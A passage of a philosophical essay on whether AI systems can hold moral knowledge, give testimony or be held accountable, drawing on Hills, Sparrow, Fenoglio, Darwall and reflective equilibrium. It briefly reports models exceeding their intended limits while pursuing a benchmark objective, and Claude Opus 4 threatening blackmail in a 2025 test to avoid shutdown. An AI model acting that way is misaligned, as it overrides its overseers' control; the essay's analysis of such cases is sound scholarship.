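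However, we don't usually check other people's moral reliability by counting their correct verdicts. Woolman's readers had no list of moral truths to compare with his record, but they could see that his charge of inconsistency against slave-owning Christians was fair. His reasons could persuade people who had no idea how often he was right, which suggests that a moral judge should be able to give reasons as well as correct answers.

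### Eleanor and her friend

Gudmunsen quotes Alison Hills's example of someone who has a moral answer without the reasons for it. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. She asks a friend, who is normally trustworthy and reliable, instead of thinking about the issues any further. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

Nobody would object if Eleanor took the friend's word that the butcher closes at five. But many philosophers, whom Hills calls pessimists about moral testimony, think there is something wrong with forming a moral belief this way. They object to moral deference, which means treating someone's word as enough to settle a moral question. They usually don't object to children learning morality from their parents, or to adults taking advice and then thinking it over.

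Gudmunsen reports several explanations of what is wrong with moral deference. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa think the trouble is that moral experts are hard to identify. This is the calibration problem again, since Eleanor can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather but has no comparable way to check her friend's moral record. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen are more concerned with character. Mogensen thinks the beliefs people live by should express their own character, but Eleanor's new belief expresses her friend's.

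Hills's own explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of "the connections between moral reasons and moral conclusions". If the friend is reliable and eating meat is wrong, a reliabilist will say that Eleanor knows it is wrong. But she may not realise that eating chicken is wrong too. If her friend's reason was that farm animals suffer, Eleanor could not work out whether that reason applied to mussels, or what to say to a farmer whose animals lived well.

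Understanding would also help Eleanor if her friend were wrong. She has learned only the verdict, and nothing that could make her doubt it. If she knew that the case against meat rested on suffering, she could notice when there was no suffering. Premise 1 is more plausible as a claim about this kind of understanding than about knowledge. The judge can recite that slavery is permissible because scripture allows it. To understand why slavery is wrong, he would have to see that a reason his whole circle accepts fails to support its conclusion. Seeing that comes close to grasping that a justified claim can be false.

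Even so, understanding comes in degrees. A small child who knows that hitting is wrong because it hurts has some moral understanding, even if she has never considered that an accepted reason might be a bad one. Premise 1 seems true only of the fuller understanding that people need when accepted reasons are misleading. The argument requires enough moral understanding to judge new cases, which is more than the child's but less than this fuller kind.

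### A machine that copies what people did

Gudmunsen imagines a machine that seems to have all of Eleanor's problems. In the distant future, computer scientists collect "snapshots" of human moral decisions from hundreds of years of history, covering almost every circumstance. Each snapshot records the physical facts of a situation, including the people's roles and relationships. The moral decision machine surveys its situation, finds a snapshot that matches in every relevant respect, and does what the human did. If the situation changes, it searches again.

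Suppose a machine has to negotiate with a hostage-taker at two in the morning, in a building with three entrances and reporters outside. It finds a negotiator who once faced the same circumstances and repeats what he did, including any explanations he gave. Gudmunsen argues that the machine thereby responds to the same moral reasons as the negotiator did. He relies on the widely held view that moral facts depend on empirical ones, so two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way.

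Gudmunsen accepts that the machine might behave oddly. It could begin by talking patiently through a megaphone and then, if the man refused to surrender, match the new situation to one in which a reckless officer stormed the building. He thinks the machine would be erratic but still as responsive to moral reasons as an average human, who is responsive enough by Gudmunsen's definition.

That definition looks harder to defend if the snapshots come from the judge's port. The machine would then return a runaway slave to his owner, as most of the people it copied would have done. Gudmunsen compares a machine with outdated snapshots to a human time traveller, who would still respond adequately to moral reasons. But a time traveller from the port could talk to people and change his mind, whereas the machine can only consult its database.

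Gudmunsen also claims that the machine has moral understanding, because it responds adequately to moral reasons. This seems mistaken, because he concedes earlier in the chapter that the machine might be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons for its actions, and on Hills's definition an agent who can't identify a reason can't grasp what follows from it. The machine's behaviour in new cases wouldn't settle the question either. It would refuse chicken as well as beef if the people in its snapshots had refused both, but only because it had looked up both answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about intelligence, using an imaginary machine that carries on a conversation by retrieving stored replies.

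Language models are different in this respect. A trained model computes its answers from numbers that were adjusted during training. It doesn't look them up in its training text, although Gudmunsen mentions language models as systems that search large databases quickly. People can always describe a situation that nobody has written about before, so the model must have picked up some general patterns linking features of situations to verdicts. Experiments are needed to test whether these patterns are the right ones, but Block's objection alone doesn't show that a language model lacks understanding.

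The moral decision machine also defers to humans, treating what the human did as conclusive whatever other evidence it has. Gudmunsen thinks this is harmless as far as knowledge is concerned, because the machine is "morally blind" and may rely on humans as a blind person relies on directions. But a blind person who fails to reach the station finds out that the directions were bad, while the machine could follow bad moral directions forever without any such sign of error.

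His real objection is that deference undermines autonomy. The machine's actions don't come from its own values, so it can't be responsible for them and is not a moral agent. He suspects the same is true of systems trained on human feedback, and perhaps of language models. A reliabilist could accept this objection about agency and still insist that the machine knows what it ought to do.

### What machine ethicists require

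Writers on machine ethics often disagree because they are setting conditions for different things. The condition closest to premise 1 concerns moral judgement. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks thinks that making a moral judgement involves stepping back from one's own motives and asking whether it would be right to act on them. No description of an act settles this question. Someone who takes "right" to mean "maximises happiness", and cannot wonder whether maximising happiness is right, does not make moral judgements in this sense, even if her theory is correct. Moral judgements can be false, so this is a condition on agency rather than on knowledge.

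Sparks thinks a machine trained to predict human verdicts or to maximise a fixed reward would lack this distance from its own motives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. But with enough observation, such a machine could become certain. In the judge's port, it might learn beyond doubt that most of the people it observed wanted slavery to continue. Sparks wants it to be able to ask, even then, whether satisfying them would be right. He doesn't think this is impossible, but he admits nobody knows what form such lasting doubt would take in a computer, or whether probabilities could express it.

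Sparks's condition seems too demanding for moral judgement in general. A utilitarian who has never questioned her theory still makes a moral judgement when she condemns torture, even if she is dogmatic. The condition is more plausible for machines that act for millions of people, because their unquestioned mistakes could do far more harm.

Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally, and an agent needs it before it can ask whether an act is right. Graff argued in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2024 that artificial agents lack it and that this limits what they can do. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency*, which cites Graff, considers how moral sensitivity might depend on hormones, feelings and interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Moral sensitivity is mainly a condition on agency, but it also affects what an agent can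 know. For example, a guest who doesn't notice that someone at the table has gone quiet can't know that his joke was cruel.

If having a body is just how humans notice such things, a machine might notice them another way, for example by comparing the quiet guest's behaviour with how she behaved earlier. Bodies are also not always good moral guides. The judge presumably had normal hormones, yet he could watch a slave auction without feeling ill.

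Many engineers would be content with less. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Colin Allen recommended aiming first for "functional morality", in which a system behaves as if it were making ethical decisions. Critics object that this "as if" approach isn't as neutral about ethics as it seems, because it assumes we can learn what is right from patterns in what people do and approve of. The same action can be kind or corrupt depending on the reasons for it. For example, a landlord who lowers a widow's rent may pity her, or he may want her to lie for him in court. These critics think we should trust a machine only if it acts for reasons it could justify to others. Their condition concerns the justification behind behaviour, so it falls between a condition on behaviour and a condition on agency.

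A machine's reasons matter even if, as an engineer might point out, users only ever see its behaviour, because reasons affect behaviour sooner or later. The corrupt landlord will put the rent back up after the trial. A machine that copied kind acts without the reasons for them could go wrong in the same way when circumstances change.

The philosopher Oluwaseun Sanwoolu defends a version of the "as if" approach that is based on Kant's ethics and judges AI systems by their behaviour. According to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), she accepts that these systems are not moral agents and lack practical judgement, the ability Kantians rely on to apply a principle to particular circumstances. But she thinks that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a similar job because they are designed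 to be sensitive to context, and so could form maxims, or principles of action, that take account of morally important facts, such as that someone made a promise under duress. She compares these systems to children, who copy honest adults before they are fully formed moral agents.

But a transformer is sensitive to whatever context helped it in training, which may not be the context that matters morally. A system trained on the port's contracts would learn to check for the buyer's signature and ignore whether the person being sold had agreed. The comparison with children is only partly reassuring, since parents hope that imitation will lead to more than imitation.

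Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, sets the most detailed conditions on behaviour. He assumes that language models have no moral understanding and asks whether they reliably act as a human moral agent would. He thinks the older standard of moral competence, for which he cites Graff among others, puts too much weight on inner capacities that these models lack. His ten criteria include sensitivity to context, openness to correction and the ability to give people satisfactory reasons. He treats justification as a performance that the public can assess. The reasons may come after the decision and need not describe what produced it.

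Brophy's main example is a self-driving public bus. His criteria could have supported opposite actions by such a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955, when a human driver ordered Rosa Parks to give up her seat to a white passenger. The first criterion, moral concordance, requires a system's behaviour to match widely accepted moral principles and social norms. By the drivers' usual practice and the views of most white residents, the bus should have given the same order, but many Black residents would have called that order unjust. Another criterion, moral imagination, covers contributing to moral progress beyond what a system's training data contained, and would favour letting Parks keep her seat. To decide which criterion mattered more, whoever applied them would need their own view about whether segregation was wrong. Brophy leaves open who would be responsible for the bus's behaviour,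 but suggests that responsibility probably lies with designers, companies or regulators collectively.

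## Can a machine be held to answer for a moral claim?

If a self-driving bus told Rosa Parks to give up her seat, she could refuse, but she would have nobody on board to argue with. A human driver who gives that order has to defend it when a passenger objects, and people may think less of him if he can't. He is accountable, meaning others can challenge, criticise and sanction him for what he says and does. The second half of premise 4 is that learning from a record does not make a system accountable in this way. A system could therefore understand cruelty perfectly and still be unable to answer for calling something cruel.

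### A life behind the words

Sparrow takes his view of moral authority from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who wrote about "the personal in ethics". In Sparrow's example, Adam lets an app decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father. If they stop, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another decade in poorer health. Sparrow compares Adam with Charles, who takes his car to a garage that a friend recommends and follows the engineer's advice. If the advice is bad, Charles can tell himself that he acted sensibly. But if Adam comes to think that he was wrong to let his father die, having used the best app available will not comfort him, because his remorse will be about his own decision.

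Adam may still ask for advice, and Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. Gaita distinguishes people who have something to say on a subject from people who do not, even when both use the same words. A widow who once had to decide about her husband's treatment might tell Adam that he will have to live with either choice. The sentence would be banal on a tea towel, but she can stand behind it because her life and way of speaking show that she knows what it means. Sparrow argues that machines have no such lives, and no faces or bodies that could show whether they speak seriously or glibly. He concludes that, since we could not tell a wise machine from a foolish one, a machine is neither and can advise Adam only as a book can.

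But a book can make a moral case without its author present. Most of Cugoano's readers never saw his face or heard his voice. Surviving slavery gave his words a weight that the same text from a machine would lack. Part of that weight was evidence, because he could describe what he had been through. Other parts of his case were arguments, and an argument against slavery is equally sound whoever makes it. Woolman's charge of inconsistency would have been just as fair coming from a slaveholder. Sparrow could reply that such arguments are often "motivationally inert". That may be true, but a judge who accepted Woolman's argument without being moved by it would still have learned something.

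People also misjudge whose moral views deserve attention. The judge's friends took a magistrate's opinion seriously and ignored a slave's, and they would have claimed to see the difference in the two men's bearing. Sparrow could reply that they confused moral authority with rank. He would be right, but his reply implies that a speaker's life and manner are fallible evidence of wisdom, and there might be other evidence for a speaker without a face.

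### The testimony gap

Sparrow et al. offer a more general argument, which applies to factual claims as well as moral ones. It has five steps:

1. To assert something is to act. The speaker undertakes to defend the claim with reasons if someone challenges it.
2. Only an agent that people can hold responsible can undertake this.
3. People cannot hold machines responsible for their outputs.
4. So machines do not assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
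5. These outputs therefore give nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a human being vouches for them.

The first step comes from Brandom, who imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab her favourite toy and leave. She doesn't mean what she says, because she doesn't know what it commits her to doing. Sparrow et al. make a similar point about ChatGPT, which could say that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. Stopping is a poor test, since driverless cars do stop at red lights. Their better point is that nobody could hold the system responsible if it failed to stop.

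For the third step, Sparrow et al. rely on what they call a near consensus that machines are not moral agents. Their own explanation is that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to tell remorse from, say, irritation at being caught, which we do by looking at faces and listening to voices. They ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. But they say their argument works for anyone who accepts the third step, whatever the reason.

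People who vouch for a machine cannot pass their responsibility on to it. If someone disputes its output, "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a justification, a distinction Sparrow et al. take from the philosopher John McDowell. The person vouching has to give grounds for trusting the machine. She need not explain how it works, and it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it work reliably. Even then, the community may later decide that this trust was irresponsible, much as judges may overturn a precedent. Sparrow et al. therefore think that people can only cover the testimony gap, never close it. The gap is worse when nobody has vouched for the machine, as when we blame a hospital manager for a computer's diagnosis that he never endorsed and could not have checked.

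### Thermometers and tree rings

The fifth step seems false of instruments. Suppose a climber finds an old thermometer, tests it in melting snow and under her own tongue, and then uses it to learn that her companion has a fever. Her belief is justified, although nobody has asserted it and the thermometer's maker may be long dead. A forester can likewise know a felled oak's age by counting its rings, without anyone having vouched for the oak.

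Sparrow et al. accept part of this. They report Brandom's view that if a parrot reliably squawks "red" near red things, we can infer that something red is nearby, just as we could from a photocell, and they add that whoever draws the inference is responsible for it. The climber is therefore responsible for her belief about the fever. But people are responsible in this sense for all their beliefs, including those they get from their own eyesight, so this is not a special problem for machines.

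The climber has nobody to whom she can refer a doubter. If a doctor had told her about the fever, she could refer the doubter to the doctor, who would have to defend the diagnosis. A machine's output can therefore be evidence without being testimony. This is consistent with the fourth step but not the fifth, at least if the fifth means that an output is worthless until somebody vouches for it.

The calibration problem makes it harder to treat moral claims as instrument readings. If an untested machine printed only the words "slavery is wrong", the judge would have little reason to change his mind. But if it printed Woolman's charge of inconsistency, he could check the charge against his own beliefs without taking anyone's word for it. The argument would deserve an answer even if its words had come together by chance. A machine that cannot testify can therefore still give people reasons to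 change their moral beliefs, if they can assess those reasons themselves.

### What a chatbot's side of the conversation lacks

Habermas thought that speakers make three kinds of claim when they try to reach an understanding. A nurse who tells a colleague "you shouldn't have shouted at that patient" implies that the colleague did shout, that shouting at patients is wrong, and that she means what she says. These are claims to truth, rightness and sincerity, and the colleague can dispute any of them. Monti argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that a chatbot lacks the relations that support such claims, because it has no experience of the world in which the shouting happened, shares no social life with the colleague as a peer, and has no inner states to be sincere about.

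Monti also objects that chatbots adapt to users without reflecting on their own norms. For example, if developers ban a word, their chatbot cannot use it, and cannot contest or revise the ban. A conversation may convince a user of something, but the chatbot does not become convinced of it with her. Monti thinks better explanations of the chatbot's answers would help, because giving them would treat the user as someone it owes reasons to, but the conversation still would not be reciprocal.

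The banned word is a weaker example than it seems. A nurse whose contract forbids her to discuss a case cannot use certain words either, but she can complain to a manager, who might change the rule. A chatbot can also write a complaint about its rules if asked. One difference is that nobody has to read or answer the chatbot's complaint, and this depends on the company that runs the chatbot as well as on the chatbot itself.

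Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks a different part of the practice is missing. He accepts that chatbots take part in communication, because people interpret and respond to their outputs, but he thinks they do not undertake commitments, hold entitlements or keep track of anyone else's. On his view, an output has no standing unless a human takes it up. The human user decides whether it is correct, and only humans answer for what happens when someone acts on it. More capable models do not change this, though they make it easier to forget.

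Fenoglio applies this to a security incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported in July 2026. Models pursuing a benchmark objective had found an unforeseen way to reach it and exceeded their intended limits before human monitors intervened. Fenoglio argues that the machines' speed affected who was in control but not who was accountable, because people had set the objective, configured the permissions and answered for the breach.

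Fenoglio's test for whether a speaker can undertake a commitment concerns the speaker's social position, not its behaviour. Others must be able to challenge and sanction the speaker, and it must bear the consequences if they withdraw its entitlements. Benchmarks measure behaviour, so no benchmark could show that a model passes. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

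The judge's port poses a problem for this test. Courts in many slave colonies refused to hear enslaved people testify against white people. If a speaker's standing depends on whether the existing participants recognise it, an enslaved woman who told such a court that her flogging was unjust had no standing to say so. Yet she did make a claim, and the court wronged her by ignoring it. Fenoglio could reply that other enslaved people recognised her standing, and that his theory describes who has standing, not who deserves it. But then the theory can show that chatbots lack standing now, but not whether they should have it.

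### The authority to make a demand

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall asked what people presuppose when they make moral demands. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could tell him you are in pain, a reason to move that anyone else could have given him. Or you could demand that he get off, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make claims on him. Darwall thought moral obligations are always connected with demands like this. To make one sincerely, you must suppose that the man can recognise your authority and hold himself to the demand. You must also accept that he has the same authority to make demands of you.

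The colonial courts did not respect this mutual authority, because they convicted enslaved people of crimes while denying them the right to accuse their masters. On Darwall's view, a court that called a woman guilty, and not merely dangerous, treated her as someone who could answer to others. That committed it to recognising her authority to demand answers too. This explains what the test of position left out, which is that the woman had the authority to accuse the man who flogged her even though the court refused to recognise it.

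A chatbot could tell the judge that flogging causes agony. It could also pass on the woman's demand that he stop, much as a letter could. To make the demand in its own right, it would need to belong to the moral community, all of whose members, Darwall thought, can demand that the flogging stop. It would have to be open to blame as well as able to blame others, because otherwise it would have authority over people that they did not have over it. Darwall's account doesn't rule out a machine belonging, since that depends on whether the machine could recognise a legitimate demand and hold itself to it.

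### Capacities and practices

Semler denies that moral agents need to have experiences and judges them by their capacities instead. She defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. For example, a man may have to choose between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower way that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it as a reason against the quick route and change his decision. Semler argues that he could do all this without feeling anything.

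She then imagines a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. The zombie harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler doesn't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible.

The zombie example is a good reply to people who think responsibility requires inner experience, but only a partial reply to Sparrow. A zombie with a human body would have a face as expressive as ours and could have lived among people for years, whereas a language model has no such face or history. Semler also admits that her claim is partly speculative, because no known beings have moral understanding without consciousness. She doesn't expect to persuade those who put emotions at the centre of moral responsibility.

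In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that present systems do not qualify as moral agents because they lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence. She also distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents whom we can hold responsible, which seems to leave room for a machine that does wrong without deserving blame. Even a fully responsible machine would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community if it were not conscious.

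Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), recommend abandoning the dispute about what moral agency requires, which they consider confused and of little practical use. They propose asking instead how far people should include artificial systems in practices that normally assume responsible participants. A hospital could ask whether its ethics committee should record a program's objections, whether doctors should have to reply to them, and who should apologise if the program is wrong. It could decide to record the objections without requiring doctors to reply, which is more useful than a single verdict on whether the program is a moral agent. But the hospital still needs to know something about the program's capacities, because there would be little point in making doctors reply if the program would repeat its objection whatever they said.

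Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, tries to combine the two approaches. In a capacities-first approach, we start with general requirements, such as rationality, autonomy and consciousness, and check whether a candidate meets them. In a practice-first approach, we start with a particular social setting and look at what the people in it expect of one another. Stenseke observes that we don't normally check whether the people we meet have the capacities of moral agents. When someone wrongs us, we ask why, and we consider their capacities when deciding whether to blame them. We also expect more from a close friend than from a stranger. Since the two approaches sometimes give different answers about who is a moral agent, he proposes a theory of the "co-construction" of moral agency to connect them.

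The port example shows why some combination of capacities and practices is necessary. The port's practices excluded enslaved people from moral argument, and those people's capacities show that the exclusion was unjustified. But a person's capacities don't determine whether she has made a promise or accepted a job as a nurse. It seems plausible that capacities give someone a claim to inclusion, while practices determine much of what that person has to answer for. If so, a machine with the right capacities could be left out of the practice only because people refused to include it.

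### A sedative in the tea

Suppose a company sells care homes a chatbot that advises their staff. A care assistant asks it whether she may hide a sedative in the tea of a resident who keeps refusing the drug. The chatbot answers that this would be acceptable because he would sleep better. She objects that he understands what the drug is and has said no. The chatbot replies that she is right, that it would be wrong to drug him secretly, and that it withdraws its earlier answer. The care home reports the conversation to the company, which changes the chatbot's instructions a week later so that it stops approving of secret medication.

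| Event | Who is committed to a moral claim? | Who can be sanctioned for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot approves of the sedative | Nobody directly, though the company has vouched for the chatbot's advice | The company |
| The care assistant objects | The care assistant | The care assistant |
| The chatbot withdraws its approval | Nobody new | Nobody new |
| The company changes the instructions | The company | The company |

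Perhaps nobody at the company has ever thought about hidden sedatives, and most people there would be appalled by the chatbot's answer. The company vouched for the chatbot's advice in general, so it has to answer for selling the chatbot without adequate checks, but not for believing that secret sedation is acceptable. Somebody is therefore responsible for the output, although nobody made the moral claim it seems to express. If the company had sold the chatbot only for planning shifts and had warned staff not to ask it for moral advice, the company would have less to answer for, and the care assistant would have more.

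She takes part in the practice in the ordinary way. She gives a reason, and her colleagues can criticise her if it is a bad one. If she had followed the chatbot's first answer, her employer could have dismissed her, and blaming the chatbot would have been at best an excuse.

The chatbot's withdrawal of its advice resembles a person's but has few of the same consequences. If a senior nurse had withdrawn the same advice, we would expect her to advise people differently the next day and to warn anyone she had already misled. The chatbot's withdrawal only added words to the text it used to compute later replies in that conversation. It could have given the original answer to a care assistant in another home a minute later.

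The company then treats the chatbot as something to repair. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted resenting or forgiving a person with treating him as someone to be managed or cured. The company's engineers don't resent the chatbot or try to convince it, and they give it no chance to defend its first answer. This does no harm here, because the first answer was bad. But the company could have replaced a good answer with a more profitable one in the same way.

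The table omits the resident, even though he has the clearest authority to demand that nobody drug him secretly. If the care assistant had done so, she would have owed him an apology, and the company might have owed him one too. An apology from the chatbot would not have replaced either.

### Memory and a lasting identity

If the chatbot remembered its conversations, withdrawing an answer could have more consequences. It could give the next care assistant better advice and send a correction to anyone it had misled. People could also point out when it contradicted what it had said in March. Fenoglio treats persistent memory as part of the software built around a model, not as a source of accountability. Memory is certainly not enough for accountability, since a diary also preserves what someone said but can't be held accountable for it. But some lasting record seems necessary, because nobody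 can hold a speaker to a claim if nothing connects the speaker to it. The company would also have to be unable to delete the record at will, because otherwise the chatbot's commitments would last only as long as they were convenient.

A lasting identity is harder to provide, because the company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. If one copy withdraws a claim, it is unclear whether the others have withdrawn it too. People would have to decide whether the speaker is the individual copy, the model, or a registered name under which the company runs one model after another. Corporations show that such conventions can work, since a bank has to honour a contract even after everyone who signed it has retired.

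A legislature could also require the chatbot to have a licence and a fund for paying damages. But taking money from the fund would sanction the chatbot only if the loss affected something it was trying to achieve. Otherwise the fund would be insurance, and the people who paid into it would bear the cost. Suspending the licence might sanction a system with lasting aims of its own, if Semler is right that something can have desires without feelings.

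Penalties alone would still not give the chatbot the mutual authority that Darwall describes. It would also have to be able to contest a correction, and somebody would have to be obliged to reply. People could set up such a procedure, but the company would have a dubious motive for supporting it, because a chatbot that officially answered for its own advice could take the blame for the company's mistakes. This is a good reason to be cautious about the company's answer to Behdadi and Munthe's question.

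### Knowing without having to answer

Even if nobody ever gives the chatbot this kind of position, it might still have moral knowledge. Epistemic standing covers both being credited with knowledge and presenting a claim as known, and an agent can be entitled to one without the other. A three-year-old who watched Maxi's mother move the chocolate knows where it is, although nobody would hold her to her word as they would an adult. The judge has all the standing his port can give him to pronounce on slavery, but he doesn't know that slavery is permissible, because it isn't.

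Sparrow et al., Monti and Fenoglio give reasons to doubt that a chatbot can present a moral claim as known. A reliabilist can accept all of these and still say that the chatbot knows the claim, if it has beliefs and they come from a reliable process. Brandom's followers would disagree, because on his account crediting someone with knowledge includes attributing a commitment to her, and the chatbot has not undertaken one. But they would have to explain how the three-year-old can know where the chocolate is. They might say that she becomes a speaker because adults treat her as one before she fully is. It is not obvious why people could never do the same for a machine.

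The second half of premise 4 therefore rules out moral knowledge only if we also accept a theory that knowing something involves being answerable for it. Without that theory, it supports a narrower conclusion about who can assert moral claims. This conclusion still matters to the care assistant, who has good reason to want a person to answer for the advice she follows. But the lack of such a person is not evidence that the advice is wrong, or that the system producing it doesn't know it is right.

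## Could a machine discover that the moral views it learned are wrong?

An agent that finds a mistake in its own moral education has used the difference between truth and justification, because it concludes that a view is false even though every reason it learned to accept supported that view. If a machine did this after learning only from a record, the first half of premise 4 would be wrong. But the discovery would be hard to prove, because the usual checks on the machine's moral verdicts, such as comparing them with what people wrote or what raters prefer, would all count against the new verdict.

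People correct accepted moral views in at least three ways. They remove inconsistencies, listen to people nobody had consulted, and form new concepts. A machine that has only text can do some of these better than others.

### Removing inconsistencies

Reflective equilibrium, which Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a systematic way to remove inconsistencies. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes the "wide" version that Norman Daniels set out in 1979. It goes roughly as follows:

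1. Collect moral judgements and discard any that people made in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest.
2. Look for principles that explain the remaining judgements.
3. Test the judgements and principles against background theories, such as findings in psychology, which should have independent support.
4. Where there is a conflict, revise whatever has the weakest support, then start again.

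Rawls considered the principle that whatever the majority wants is just. This implies that a majority may justly ban a minority's religion. The principle seems plausible at first, but most people are surer that such a ban is unjust, so they restrict the principle.

A machine could do much of this with text alone, because the judgements, principles and theories are all written down, and it can compare far more of them than a philosopher could. But a coherent set of views can be false. In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the country sometimes asks its best citizens to die for it, and that states could already compel vaccination, so Virginia could demand this lesser sacrifice. His judgements about cases fitted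 well with the principle that covered them and with a theory of heredity that many respected scientists accepted.

Brophy replies to worries of this kind that we can compare coherent outlooks as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how well they fit the evidence and how simple they are. This helps with Holmes's theory of heredity, which later evidence undermined, but less with his principle that the state may sterilise people for the public good. An official who gave up the biology could still have held that principle and found other people to sterilise. Simplicity does not count against the principle either, since "the public good comes first" is simpler than most principles that protect individuals.

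### Training on written principles

Brophy's main proposal is that developers who try to align a language model with human values are already doing something like wide reflective equilibrium. He matches the parts of the method to the stages of training:

| Reflective equilibrium | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered moral judgements | The text from which the model first learns |
| Considered judgements | Example answers and human ratings |
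| Moral principles | The tendencies that training gives the model |
| Background theories | Written principles, other instructions and knowledge of the world |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of answering, criticism and revision |

The comparison fits Constitutional AI best, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and revises the answer. For example, if a man asks how to read his wife's messages secretly, the model might first explain how, then criticise that answer for helping him invade her privacy, and suggest instead that he talk to her. The developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its preferences replace human ratings.

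In this example the model changes its answer to fit the principle, but it cannot change the principle to fit its judgement about a case, as Rawls did with majority rule. Brophy makes this criticism himself and wants revision to go in both directions. He suggests scoring how well a model's judgements cohere with its principles and with ethical theories, and having people reconsider the constitution if conflicts persist.

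Revision in one direction can still correct particular verdicts. If Virginia's officials had written a constitution for a model in 1927 and included a general principle of equal treatment, the model might have concluded that sterilising Carrie Buck violated it. But if they had included Holmes's principle, training would have made the model defend sterilisation more consistently.

Brophy also has trouble deciding where the constitution belongs. He lists drafts of it among the considered judgements, and the constitution itself among both the principles and the background theories. Background theories are supposed to provide an independent check on the principles, but developers get no such check from a document in which they wrote those principles down. Brophy concedes that a constitution is a set of instructions for the model rather than a theory with support of its own.

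Brophy compares reflection to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In a 2025 Anthropic simulation, the company's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy treats this as a conflict between the model's principles and its judgements under stress. If he is right, the testers found the conflict and had to decide what to change. Brophy accepts that designers, not the model, do the genuine reflecting. His proposal shows how a company could discover that its model's moral views are wrong, but not how the model could.

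### What the files left out

Carrie Buck's lawyer called no witnesses for her. When the institution's board asked whether she had anything to say about the sterilization, she replied that it was up to her people. A machine that read the files in 1930 could have noticed that they contained almost nothing from the patients. It could also have guessed, from what people had written elsewhere about wanting children, that many patients would object. So it could have had good reason to suspect the Supreme Court was wrong.

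The machine could not have read what happened to Carrie's sister Doris. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould recounted in a 1984 essay that doctors sterilised her in 1928 and told her they were operating on her appendix. She and her husband tried for years to have a child, and she learned the truth only about half a century later. New testimony like this adds facts that nobody had written down. It can also correct a sympathetic guess, since someone imagining a patient's objections may think of the operation but not the lie.

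A historian could have visited Doris Buck. A system that talks to people could also have asked her, but it would then have relied on more than a record.

### "Personal" reasons

Sometimes even the people who suffer a wrong lack the words to report it. Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, describes the case of Carmita Wood, who started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later, a promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor, who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. The stress gave her chronic pain in her arm. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and left in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefits and an official asked why she had left, she could only say that her reasons were "personal", and the department rejected her claim.

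In 1975 Wood went for help to a former colleague, Lin Farley, who belonged to a group of women that met to compare their experiences. Wood told the group what the professor had done, and every woman there recognised it from her own life. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the behaviour to advertise it, so someone suggested "sexual harassment".

Wood's story is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's main example of what she calls hermeneutical injustice. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, Fricker (2006) argues that unequal power can distort a society's shared ways of understanding experience. Women had too little influence over those shared ideas, so Wood had no concept that fitted what had happened to her. She could have told the official that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that would not have explained why she had to leave. Fricker thinks Wood could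 not fully understand the experience herself. Clanchy reports that some critics doubt this, because Wood chose to take her problem to a feminist group and so must have had some idea of what kind of problem it was. The critics seem right, but even on their view Wood needed the new concept to make the official understand.

The concept of sexual harassment corrected a moral view that many people had accepted without putting it into words, namely that such behaviour was a private matter and that a woman who left because of it had simply chosen to leave. Its inventors drew on existing law. According to *Epistemic Injustice and #MeToo*, American feminists and lawyers had to argue that sexual harassment violated statutes that nobody had written with it in mind. In "New Words for Old Wrongs" (2018; abstract in the Diversity Reading List), Ishani Maitra argues that such labels present an experience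 as a new instance of a wrong people already recognise, but also distort it. This could happen with "harassment", which suggests repeated pestering and may seem not to fit a single assault.

A machine could have combined the words "sexual" and "harassment" as easily as anyone, but it would have had more trouble finding out that there was something to name. Bartlett (2022) explains in *Children and Marginalization* that marginalised people's experiences do not enter the stock of shared concepts. A machine trained on the benefit office's files would have learned that women often left jobs for personal reasons. With enough files, it might have noticed that they left some departments far more often than others, and suspected a common cause. But to learn the cause, it would have needed a conversation like the one in Farley's group, where one woman's story led the others to tell theirs.

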